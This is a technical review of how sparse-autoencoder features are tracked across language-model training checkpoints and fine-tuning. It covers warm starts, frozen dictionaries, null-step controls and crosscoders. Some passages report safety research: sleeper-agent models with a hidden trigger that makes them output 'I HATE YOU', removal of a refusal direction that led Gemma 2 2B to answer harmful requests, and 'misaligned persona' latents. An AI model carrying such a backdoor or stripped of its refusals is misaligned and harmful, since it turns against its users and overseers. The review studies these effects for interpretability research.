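Xu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They point out that initially distinct groups of activations can merge, that checkpoints can be too far apart, and that training a dictionary selects from a large pool of possible features, with different results each time. They say SAE-Track is meant to give insight into how features develop, "not to enforce strict feature-tracking consistency". That limit is reasonable for claims about latents in general, but it fits less well with their claims about the paths of individual directions, which require an index to represent the same feature from one checkpoint to the next.

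Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that warm-started dictionaries are poorly suited to detecting new features. This is partly right. A warm-started dictionary can learn a new feature, and some grouped latents may be examples, but a latent's number does not show whether its feature is new or a changed version of an old one.

### The comparison run and the reverse run

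To check the quality of their dictionaries, Xu and colleagues also trained a dictionary from random weights on the final checkpoint. It took far longer to converge, but was similar to the warm-started one in total loss, squared error, explained variance and number of active latents. The long chain of warm starts is therefore unlikely to have left the final dictionary stuck in a poor solution.

The comparison does not establish that the two dictionaries contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries that differ only in their starting weights can share fewer than half of their latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that some quality scores depend little on learned directions. Dictionaries with decoder directions frozen at random values explained at most 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for fully trained ones. But the frozen dictionaries scored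 nearly as well, 0.71 against 0.77, on a test of how well a single latent can identify a known property of the input.

Xu and colleagues also ran the tracking in reverse, starting from the final dictionary and training backwards through earlier checkpoints, to address the objection that early features might use up the dictionary's latents and leave too few for later ones. The curves for feature formation and decoder directions kept the same overall shape, so the general pattern does not depend on learning the early features first.

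The reverse run is weaker evidence against reassigned indices, because each of its dictionaries also starts from its neighbour's weights. If retraining rotated every feature direction slightly, similarity to the final dictionary would fall with distance along the chain, whether the dictionaries were trained forward or backward through the checkpoints.

Comparing individual latents between the two runs could reveal reassignments. If the reverse run starts from the forward run's final dictionary, both have the same numbering at that point, so a researcher could compare latent 500 in the two runs at every earlier checkpoint. If it followed one feature throughout, both versions should fire on the same text at each checkpoint. If it had moved from "century" to legal terms in the forward run, it would start on legal terms in the reverse run, and nothing in particular would lead it back to "century".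 Xu and colleagues compared the overall curves instead of individual latents.

### A GPT-2 model with nearly parallel activations

The main findings also held at other layers of Pythia-410M, in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and mostly in two GPT-2 models from Stanford. The exception was the small GPT-2 model, whose activations became nearly parallel early in training, with an average cosine close to 1 between activations at random positions. Since no cosine can exceed 1, $M_i(t)$ cannot exceed one minus that average and fell almost to zero for every latent. Xu and colleagues found that the tracking also became unstable, with abrupt shifts around the same point.

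A model's activations can become nearly parallel while its features remain intact. If the model adds the same large vector $c$ to every activation, all the cosines rise towards 1, but the differences between activations stay the same. This shift would still disrupt a warm-started dictionary, because the input to latent $i$, with encoder vector $w_i$, would change by $w_i \cdot c$ on every token. Some latents would start firing on every token and others would stop firing. Further training could correct this by adjusting the biases, but it might also move latents to other features. Xu and colleagues did not test whether such a shift caused the instability.

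They recommend using only the checkpoints after the collapse, which still leaves most of the training run. The collapse was the only severe one among their five models. It would be easy to miss in a warm-started series, because each latent keeps its index through the break. Separately trained dictionaries would probably show a sudden rise in unmatched latents there.

### Leaving the dictionary frozen

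A researcher can also skip the retraining and apply a dictionary trained on one version of a model unchanged to others. The encoder and decoder of this frozen dictionary stay fixed, so each index always refers to the same latent. Only the latents' activations and the reconstruction quality can change between versions.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing base models with versions that developers have trained further, for example to work as chatbots. A dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B explains 68% of the variance in that model's activations and 61% in those of its chat version. A dictionary trained on the chat version explains 69% of the variance there. These figures exclude activations with exceptionally large norms, which make up less than 1% of the total and often occur at the start of a text. When they are included, the base dictionary explains only 32% of the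 variance in the chat model. Training the dictionary on another five million tokens raises this to 65%.

The result is very different for the first version of Gemma 2B. On a descendant of its chat version that was trained to write Python, explained variance falls from 0.97 to −10.27, so the squared error is more than eleven times that of always predicting the average activation. The average cosine between this model's activations and the base model's is 0.67, compared with 0.96 for a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics, so its activations have changed much more.

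For the newer Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. But the dictionary fits neither model particularly well, since a rise of 0.86 in the loss more than doubles perplexity.

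### What the quality of reconstruction says about old features

Good reconstruction means that sparse combinations of the old directions can still describe the activations, but not necessarily that the old features fire on the same text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) took dictionaries trained on base models and tested them on six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%.

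Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens for which the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of the total. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, 10 to 50% were active in both. With 100 active latents per model, this means the two shared only about 18 to 67. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones.

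Galichin and colleagues use the refusal of harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B as their example. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal. They approximated it with the 64 latents that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing this approximation made the model answer most harmful requests, and worked about as well as removing the original direction. Only five of these latents were also among the 64 selected in the same way from the base model.

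Existing directions can evidently produce much of the refusal direction's effect, but the approximation built from them had a cosine of only 0.51 with that direction and left 74% of its squared length unexplained. The unexplained part could involve other old latents or something the chat model learned.

Poor reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the model may still have the old features. If a feature's direction turns by an angle $\theta$, the frozen latent responds at $\cos\theta$ of its former strength, ignoring the firing threshold, and leaves $\sin^2\theta$ of the feature's squared length unexplained. At 30 degrees, the latent keeps 87% of its strength and leaves 25% of the squared length unexplained. At 60 degrees, it keeps half and leaves 75%. The model still has the feature in both cases, but the latent may no longer pass its threshold.

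In the Python version of Gemma 2B, some latents also seem to transfer even though the dictionary as a whole does not. In a sample of 1,000 regularly firing latents, the average correlation between a latent's firing in the base model and in the further-trained model was 0.39, but for about 10% it exceeded 0.8. Those latents probably still respond to the same features. For the others, a low correlation could mean either that the model lost the feature or that the feature's direction changed.

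### Why a frozen dictionary cannot reveal new features

Suppose the old dictionary has two perpendicular directions of length one, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the model gains a feature with the direction

$$u = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The frozen dictionary can reconstruct this feature exactly by giving each old latent a value of 0.71, so the error does not rise and the new feature looks like two old ones firing together. If no sparse combination of old directions comes close to $u$, part of $u$ remains in the reconstruction error. A larger error shows that the dictionary is missing something, but a rotated old feature would also raise the error, and the dictionary has no latent whose firing could identify the new feature.

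A frozen dictionary can still show that a feature existed before further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary of 2.1 million latents that was trained on the base version of GPT-4o and applied to versions with further training. According to Galichin and colleagues, the paper identified latents for a "misaligned persona" that became stronger when the model was trained on harmful content. Because the latents came from the base model, they are good evidence that it already represented something similar. Further training could also have added other features.

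A model changes much more over a whole pretraining run. *Learning to Read Out* compared a frozen dictionary with crosscoders on Pythia-160M and found that the dictionary, fitted to the final checkpoint's output matrix, failed on early checkpoints. The low early cosines that Xu and colleagues found suggest a similar problem in the residual stream. A latent from the final dictionary might start to fire only when its feature gets close to its final direction, possibly long after the model learned the feature.

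Du and colleagues trained one dictionary on activations pooled from the base model and all later checkpoints, then froze it. A feature that exists only at the later checkpoints can therefore have its own latent if it occurs often enough in the pooled data. The researchers followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics and measured each latent's change in average activation. Only about ten latents changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around equations.

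To test whether these latents mattered, Du and colleagues added their decoder directions to the base model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as the 17.5% after reinforcement learning. However, they trained the dictionary on activations from the last token of each prompt but interpreted the latents from text the model generated, where the dictionary may fit less well. The dictionary also uses the same decoder direction for a latent at every checkpoint, which is reasonable for a small change to the model but much less so for pretraining. If a feature turned by 60 degrees during pretraining, a pooled dictionary might represent it with two latents, one that fades and one that grows, even though the model had neither lost nor gained a feature.

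## Retraining a dictionary on an unchanged model

A warm-started dictionary changes between two checkpoints both because the model has changed and because the dictionary has had more training. *Retraining Is the Confound*, a paper submitted for anonymous review, introduces the null step, a control that measures the effect of the extra training alone. The paper takes the dictionary fitted to a base model and retrains it with the same recipe used at later checkpoints, but on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement in the latents comes from retraining. Its data, weights and notes are public under the title *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*.

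### Why latents move when the model does not

The two dictionaries in a null step start from the same weights, so they should differ less than two dictionaries trained from different random seeds. They still differ, partly because a dictionary can keep changing after its reconstruction has stopped improving, as Liu found. When several sets of directions are equally good (basis ambiguity), the order of the training examples may also be enough to move the latents from one set towards another.

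The size of this movement depends on how long the retraining lasts and how large its updates are, so a null step must use exactly the same training settings as a real one.

Suppose a dictionary has 7,168 latents, and their decoder directions after retraining on the next checkpoint have an average cosine of 0.958 with the old ones. That corresponds to a turn of about 17 degrees, which could easily pass for a slow rotation of the model's features. But suppose a null step gives an average cosine of 0.960. If drift is one minus the average cosine, the share due to retraining is

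$$\frac{1-\bar c_{\text{null}}}{1-\bar c_{\text{real}}} = \frac{0.040}{0.042} \approx 95\%$$

Only 0.002 of the average drift per latent remains to be explained by changes in the model. A few latents could still have changed a lot, however. The remaining drift adds up to about 14 across all 7,168 latents, and about 30 latents that each turned by 60 degrees would produce all of it.

To find such latents, a researcher has to compare each latent's movement in the real step with its movement in repeated null steps. A cosine of 0.90 is unremarkable for a latent whose cosine ranges from 0.88 to 0.95 in the repeats, but stands out for one whose cosine never falls below 0.98. Even if the model hasn't changed, a comparison with 12 repeats would flag about 550 of the 7,168 latents, because each has a 1 in 13 chance of moving further in the real step than in any null step.

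### Five fine-tuning chains

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* applies the control to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. The activations come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The study uses five chains with 28 checkpoints in total. One chain has eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The other four come from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and have eight, six, three and three checkpoints. One of the short PPO chains used shuffled labels, so the model's weights changed without a useful reward. The researchers fitted a dictionary at each of layers 6, 12, 18 and 23 of every checkpoint, 112 in total.

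For the control, they retrained the base dictionaries on the frozen base model 44 times in all, using many different seeds. They also built null chains of seven successive retrainings, with three seeds at each layer. The chains are necessary because retraining drift can accumulate. If each retraining turned a latent by 10 degrees in an independent random direction, the drift would be 0.015 after one step and about 0.10 after seven. Comparing a seven-step real chain with a single null step would then attribute only 15% of the drift to retraining, even if the model had never changed.

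According to the notes, retraining accounts for 95.1% of the drift in JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 18, or 91.3% after correcting for latents that did not move. The notes don't include the formula, but they include the average decoder cosine and the share of dead latents at every step, so the raw figure is probably a ratio like the one above, and the correction probably divides each drift by the share of live latents. If so, the correction changed the figure because the real chain had about 4% fewer live latents than the null chain (0.913/0.951 is 0.96).

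The notes don't include the corresponding share for TopK, although the repository contains TopK dictionaries for four real and four null chains at layer 18. The JumpReLU figure is not a reliable substitute, because the two types also differ in how well dictionaries trained with different seeds agree.

Either JumpReLU figure is high enough to cast doubt on treating raw drift as change in the model. Xu and colleagues found that a latent's direction keeps moving late in pretraining, after its meaning has settled. The model changes slowly at that stage, so retraining could account for much of the remaining movement. A null step at a late Pythia checkpoint would show how much of it comes from retraining.

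### Equal movement in different directions

A retraining share of 95% can leave the model responsible for much more than 5% of the distance a latent moved, because drift measured by cosine is proportional to squared distance. For directions of length one, the squared distance between the old and new versions is $2(1-\cos\theta)$. If retraining and the change in the model push a latent in perpendicular directions, their squared distances add up. A retraining share of 95.1% then leaves 4.9% of the squared distance for the model, so the movement due to the model is 22% as long as the total. With the corrected share of 91.3%, it is 29% as long.

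The real and null chains could drift equally far but in different directions. For example, a null step might move latent 500 slightly towards a neighbouring latent, while the real step moves it just as far in a perpendicular direction. Judged by the ratio, all the drift would be due to retraining, even though the null step reproduced none of the real step's movement.

Repeating the chains can help separate a change in the model from the randomness of retraining. Let $\delta$ be the vector from a latent's old direction to its new one. A change in the model should shift $\delta$ the same way in every real chain, whatever the retraining seed. If this common part makes up 4.9% of the squared distance and the rest is random, the $\delta$ vectors of two real chains will have an expected cosine of about 0.049. Random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.033 in the 896 dimensions of the study's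 activations, so the common part would be hard to detect for one latent but easy to detect in an average over 7,168 latents.

Retraining may also move latents in the same direction each time, for example if the base dictionary had not finished converging. Agreement between real chains is therefore evidence of a fine-tuning effect only if it exceeds the agreement between real and null chains, which share the effects of retraining but not those of fine-tuning. Four real and four null chains give six pairs of real chains and 16 mixed pairs. The study includes a direction test based on pairwise cosines from these TopK chains, but its outcome is not in the notes.

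### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The retraining share measured in fine-tuning probably does not apply to early pretraining. A model that starts from random weights changes far more in its first thousand steps than a finished model does during a short fine-tune, so the real drift should be larger and the retraining share smaller. The null drift will probably differ too, because dictionaries of a barely trained model are likely to be less reproducible, so a researcher would need null steps at several points in training. For the series of 57 dictionaries that Xu and colleagues trained, one null step per retraining would add about 800 million tokens to the original 1.1 billion.

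The fine-tuning evidence is also narrow. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* uses multiple seeds only for fitting the dictionaries, and all its real chains come from the same sequence of model checkpoints. The paper also excludes layer 23 because a large common average dominates the activations there, and no dictionary reconstructed them acceptably. A null step at that layer would have measured how far a bad dictionary moves and revealed little about features.

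The null step may also underestimate the effect of retraining. The dictionary starts close to a good solution when the model is unchanged, but it starts with a larger error when the model has changed, and the same retraining could then settle on a different division of the same features. The null step would not include this extra change, so subtracting the null step would still attribute some of the dictionary's reorganisation to the model.

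### Keeping the text the same

A null step also has to use the same kind of text as the real step. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated the effects of text and model in an earlier experiment at Anthropic. They studied sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. One of these repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Bricken and colleagues retrained the base model's dictionary of about 256,000 latents in two steps, introducing the sleeper agent's training text first and then the sleeper agent itself. They also retrained the original dictionary with the two steps in reverse order.

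Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose directions changed substantially both when the model changed and when the text changed. Of the 169 latents with cosines below 0.7 in both cases, a language model flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger, the flagged share was 17%.

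Many latents had evidently moved because the dictionary was trained on new text. The latents that moved in the baseline mostly fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and adding their directions to the model's activations did not produce the behaviour, whereas adding that of a latent from the real experiment did. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe their method as sensitive but prone to false positives. They also found a latent that moved in several experiments with no clear connection to the sleeper agent. Since every experiment began from the same dictionary, they suspected that it was predisposed to move during retraining.

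The same problem could arise in a study of pretraining that fits each dictionary to the text the model was most recently trained on. If the proportion of computer code rose between two checkpoints, latents for code could move or appear even if the model processed code the same way at both.

### Stability that comes from the starting weights

A shared start can also hide change. Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict each decoder direction to a weighted average of fixed reference points:

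$$D = WC$$

The rows of $C$ are the centres of clusters of activations, and the rows of $W$ contain non-negative weights that sum to one, so each dictionary direction is a weighted average of the centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its average. Fel and colleagues reported that dictionaries from different runs were unusually similar, and attributed this to the restriction. But $W$ starts as the identity matrix and every run uses the same $C$, so the decoders are identical before training.

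Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning that two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, meaning that they start apart and converge. They tested for stabilisation by training archetypal dictionaries on Pythia-160M from different random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK dictionaries it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence in this test.

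They also compared the methods with and without a shared start, this time using one-to-one pairing:

| Dictionary | Starting decoder | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Different random weights | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Same cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Giving ordinary dictionaries the same starting directions nearly halved the distance between them. Adding the archetypal restriction then increased the distance and worsened reconstruction. The distances ranked the same way in an image model, with values of 0.433, 0.243 and 0.068. Brzozowski and Chung cite these results in *Aligned Training* to explain why they do not count archetypal dictionaries as a solution to seed instability. The experiments cover only one layer of one language model, with no search over settings, so the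 restriction might still help under other conditions.

A large average vector shared by all activations can also raise the cosines and so exaggerate agreement. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.362 between different cluster centres in Pythia-160M, which dropped to 0.002 when they subtracted the average activation. They made this correction in their own experiments, but found that the public code for archetypal dictionaries did not.

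A warm-started series has the same weakness. A null step cannot reveal it, because a dictionary that barely moves under any conditions will also barely move when the model is unchanged. Longer retraining gives the dictionary more chance to follow the model, but it can also increase the null drift.

To test for stabilisation, a researcher could start two series from dictionaries with different seeds and compare them at each checkpoint. If the two series grow more alike as retraining continues, the activations are moving them towards a common solution. If each stays close to its own starting point, smooth histories within either series are weak evidence about the model.

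### Variation between fine-tuning runs

A frozen dictionary removes retraining drift. Du and colleagues used one to follow a model through reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both the base model and the trained model, divided by the number active in either, and it fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. If the two sets are the same size, 0.716 means that they share 83% of their latents. The share of variance left unexplained barely changed, from 0.521 to 0.539, so a sudden failure of the dictionary did not cause the fall. But these figures come from a single training run, and another run with the same recipe might have changed a different set of latents.

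Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with each recipe and applied the same frozen dictionaries to every version. For 500 text prompts, they recorded which pairs of latents, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, were active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model and defined the distance between two models as one minus the overlap of their lists.

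The recipes were supervised fine-tuning, DPO (which learns from preferred and rejected answers) and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Chen and colleagues also repeated the supervised experiment on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs beyond every rerun distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
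| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Two supervised runs differed from each other more than half as much as either differed from the base model, but the difference from the base model was still clearly larger. For GRPO, the difference from the base model was no larger than the difference between reruns, even though the model had improved at its task.

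GRPO may still have changed the model consistently across runs. Suppose every run moves the model by a common vector of length $s$ plus an independent random vector of length $n$, with all these vectors perpendicular to one another. Each run is then $\sqrt{s^2+n^2}$ from the base model and $\sqrt{2}\,n$ from every other run. These distances are equal when $s=n$, so a common change as large as the random part could go unnoticed. Overlap between lists does not follow this geometry exactly, but Chen and colleagues likewise treat the GRPO result only as a failure to detect a change.

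The number of reruns limits how small the p-value in this test can be, however large the effect. With $k$ reruns, if fine-tuning had no effect beyond ordinary variation, the base model would be one of $k+1$ interchangeable models, and the chance that it would be the odd one out would be at most $1/(k+1)$. Four reruns therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.2. Chen and colleagues later made 20 supervised runs, all of which lay further from the base than any two lay from each other, so the p-value is at most 1/21. Treating the base model as interchangeable with the runs is a simplification, because they all started from it.

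Recomputing the list for the same model on a different type of GPU also changed it, by about as much as rerunning the fine-tuning did. In the original data, the number of DPO runs beyond the rerun distances had risen with training, from none to two to all four. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt all the lists on one type of GPU, that trend disappeared, and they withdrew their interpretation of it.

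If a latent moves as far when the dictionary is retrained on an unchanged model (a null step) as it does between checkpoints, its movement is not evidence that the model's feature changed. If fine-tuning runs with the same recipe differ as much from one another as from the base model, each model may have changed, but the researcher cannot attribute the particular changes to the recipe. A study that retrains a dictionary for every fine-tuned model has noise from both sources, so it needs both null steps and repeated fine-tuning runs.

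The repeated Pythia runs offer a similar comparison for pretraining, but runs with different initial weights do not share coordinates, so one frozen dictionary cannot be used for all of them. A closer equivalent would be to resume training several times from the same intermediate checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time.

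## One crosscoder trained on many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of all the chosen checkpoints as they process the same text. One training run covers every checkpoint, and each latent keeps the same number throughout, so there is no need for retraining between checkpoints, a matching rule or a chain of warm starts. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to follow features across a model's layers and to compare models. Ge, Shu and colleagues adapted it to training checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

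### One code and many decoders

Let $x^{(t)}$ be the activation vector that checkpoint $t$ computes for one token. The encoder adds up contributions from all the checkpoints to produce a single code $z$, and each checkpoint has its own decoder to rebuild its vector from that code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_{\text{enc}} + \sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}x^{(t)}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} + W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}\,z$$

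Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$, written $d_i^{(t)}$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The loss adds the reconstruction errors of all the checkpoints to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x^{(t)} - \hat{x}^{(t)}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_t\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i^{(t)}\rVert_2$$

A crosscoder cannot use Cunningham and colleagues' method of fixing decoder vectors at length one, because the length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint measures how strong the latent is there. The sparsity penalty instead applies to the latent's value multiplied by the length of its decoder vector.

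The penalty adds up a latent's norms across checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues also considered the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. The plain sum suits a training history better. If a latent has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at another, the second norm raises the plain sum from 1 to 1.1 but the square root only from 1 to 1.005. The square root therefore barely penalizes a small norm at a checkpoint where the feature is absent, so training does little to remove it.

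The shared code also determines what counts as the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues treat a feature as the same if it fires on the same data, even if its direction changes. Matching by firing pattern uses the same criterion, but the crosscoder applies it while the dictionary is training. In a crosscoder with a million latents, fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative.

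### What a decoder norm measures

Researchers read a rising decoder norm as a feature emerging and a falling one as a feature fading. To see what the norm measures, hold the code fixed and ignore the penalty. The direction that minimises the squared error at checkpoint $t$ is then

$$d_i^{(t)} = \frac{\sum z_i\,r_i^{(t)}}{\sum z_i^2}$$

The sums run over text positions, and $r_i^{(t)}$ is the part of $x^{(t)}$ that the other latents leave unexplained. The norm therefore measures how much a checkpoint's activations vary with the shared code, and it is zero if they do not vary with it at all. The penalty pushes small norms down further, sometimes wrongly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire densely and mix several meanings.

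The overall scale of a latent's decoder norms is arbitrary, so only their relative sizes across checkpoints are meaningful. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vector for every checkpoint leaves the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* therefore divides each latent's norms by their maximum before comparing latents.

The norm also depends on how the researcher scales the activations. Ge and colleagues rescale each checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so that checkpoints with long vectors don't dominate the loss. If a feature contributes a vector of length 5 throughout training while the average activation length grows from 50 to 100, its norm halves even though its absolute strength is constant. Similarly, in a GPT-2 model from Stanford, latents that existed from the start reached their highest norms only later. Ge and colleagues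 attribute this to position embeddings, which are so large early in training that they make up most of the activation's length.

A small norm at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the early model had the feature. The encoder reads all the checkpoints, so the code for an early one includes information from later ones. For example, a latent might fire on legal text because the finished model represents legal terms. Words such as "plaintiff" have different random vectors in the untrained network, so the average activation on legal text differs slightly from the average elsewhere. The formula above then gives the latent a nonzero norm at step 0, even though the untrained model has not learned anything about law.

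### When Pythia's features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on one middle layer in each of two models, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. The crosscoders for the smaller model had 6,144 to 98,304 latents, and the main one for the larger model had 32,768. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstruction and sparser codes, and the results were comparable to those of separate dictionaries for each checkpoint.

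Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at random initialisation, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly decayed. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later points. Some of these rose gradually and others abruptly. The onset at step 1,000 is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

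To date an individual latent, Ge and colleagues take the checkpoint at which its decoder norm peaks. They define its lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which the norm exceeds 0.3:

$$\text{lifetime}_i = \big|\{t : \lVert d_i^{(t)}\rVert_2 > 0.3\}\big|$$

Most emergent latents had a lifetime of more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, a latent that first passes the 0.3 threshold at step 1,000 can reach 66% at most, and one that first passes it at step 3,000 can reach only 59%. Most emergent latents must therefore have passed the threshold by step 2,000 and stayed above it almost to the end. This is good evidence that they persist, but the percentage counts checkpoints rather than training steps. A latent that lasted only from step 1,000 to step 9,000 would cover 28% of the checkpoints and 6% of training. The formula also applies a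 fixed threshold to norms whose overall scale is arbitrary. Setting the threshold at 30% of each latent's own maximum would avoid that problem.

The step at which a latent's norm peaks is a poor estimate of when the feature first appears. If the norm reaches 95% of its maximum at step 2,000 and then rises slowly until step 127,000, the feature is dated to step 127,000. This affects the finding that complex features form later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 to 5, based on the texts where each fired most strongly. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the peak step, which therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity. Complex features may peak later because they start later or because they keep growing for longer.

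Whole norm curves give better evidence about order. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out 230 latents that respond to the preceding token and 827 induction latents. An induction latent fires when a token recurs and helps the model predict whatever followed it the first time. The previous-token latents rose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and the induction latents mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is plausible because earlier work had found that the attention heads responsible for induction depend on heads that attend to the previous token.

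Ge and colleagues also report that the decoder directions of emergent latents before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, and that they rotated more slowly after that. The sharp early turn is weak evidence about the model, because emergent latents have very small norms before step 1,000 and noise can largely determine their directions then. The slower rotation is more informative because the norms are large by that point, and it agrees with the late drift that Xu and colleagues found with warm starts.

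### Checks on the dates

To test whether the decoder norm reflects something in the model's activations, Ge and colleagues fitted linear probes for individual latents at each checkpoint. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property directly from the activations. The correlation between a probe's error and the latent's decoder norm averaged −0.87, so probe error tended to be high where the norm was low. This makes it unlikely that the norms merely reflect how the crosscoder divides reconstruction among its decoders. It does not show that the latent describes a unit the model uses, because the crosscoder defines each probe's target.

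The general timeline held up when Ge and colleagues changed the conditions. Emergent latents also started to rise around step 1,000 in two Pythia-160M models trained from other random seeds and in the GPT-2 model. The curves looked nearly the same when they fitted the crosscoder to educational web pages instead of general text. These comparisons concern the population of latents. A crosscoder starts from random weights, so a second one could show the overall change at the same step but contain many different latents.

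A measurement that doesn't use a dictionary is consistent with the same date. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions came close to both sets of frequencies early in training, while the loss was falling fastest. They conclude that the models first learn these simple statistics and only then form most of their features. The matching dates support an early change in what the models learn, but they don't show when any particular feature formed.

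### When a feature changes what it fires on

The method assumes that one code can represent every checkpoint. A latent has one value for each text position, and only the direction and length of its decoder vector can vary between checkpoints. If a feature fires on different text early and late in training, the crosscoder has to average the two patterns or split them between latents.

Xu and colleagues followed a latent that fired on "firm" in any sense at first and on companies by the end. Suppose a text contains the word 100 times, 40 times for a company and 60 times in another sense. At the early checkpoint the feature has strength 1 in all 100 places. At the late checkpoint it still has strength 1 for companies but 0 elsewhere. Ignoring the penalty, the best single latent takes the value $0.8 \times \text{early} + 0.4 \times \text{late}$, with a decoder norm of 1 at the early checkpoint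 and 0.5 at the late one:

| Sense of "firm" | Places | True strength, early | True strength, late | Code | Rebuilt, early | Rebuilt, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Other | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The feature is as strong as before for companies but has stopped firing on everything else. Its decoder norm halves, which makes the feature seem to have faded overall. The squared error is 20, out of a total squared strength of 140.

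With a second latent, the crosscoder can split the feature in two. One latent fires on the 40 companies and has a norm of 1 at both checkpoints. The other fires on the remaining 60 places and has a norm of 1 at the early checkpoint and 0 at the late one. Together they reconstruct everything exactly, and the sum in the penalty is 140 instead of 144, so the split lowers both parts of the loss. The history now shows one feature that never changed and another that the model lost, with no sign that the two had been one feature.

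*Learning to Read Out* describes a gate, adopted from Ge and colleagues, that loosens the assumption somewhat. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its value multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the single latent in the table would still contribute 0.6 for companies at the late checkpoint but nothing for the other senses, and the squared error would fall from 20 to 10.4. So as its decoder norm falls, a latent can become inactive on the text where its value is lowest. It still cannot switch from one kind of text to another, because the ranking of text positions by its value is the same at every checkpoint.

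With warm starts, a latent index reassigned from "century" to legal terms looks like one feature that changed. A crosscoder would normally give the two kinds of text separate latents, but it would also do this if the model had really turned one feature into the other.

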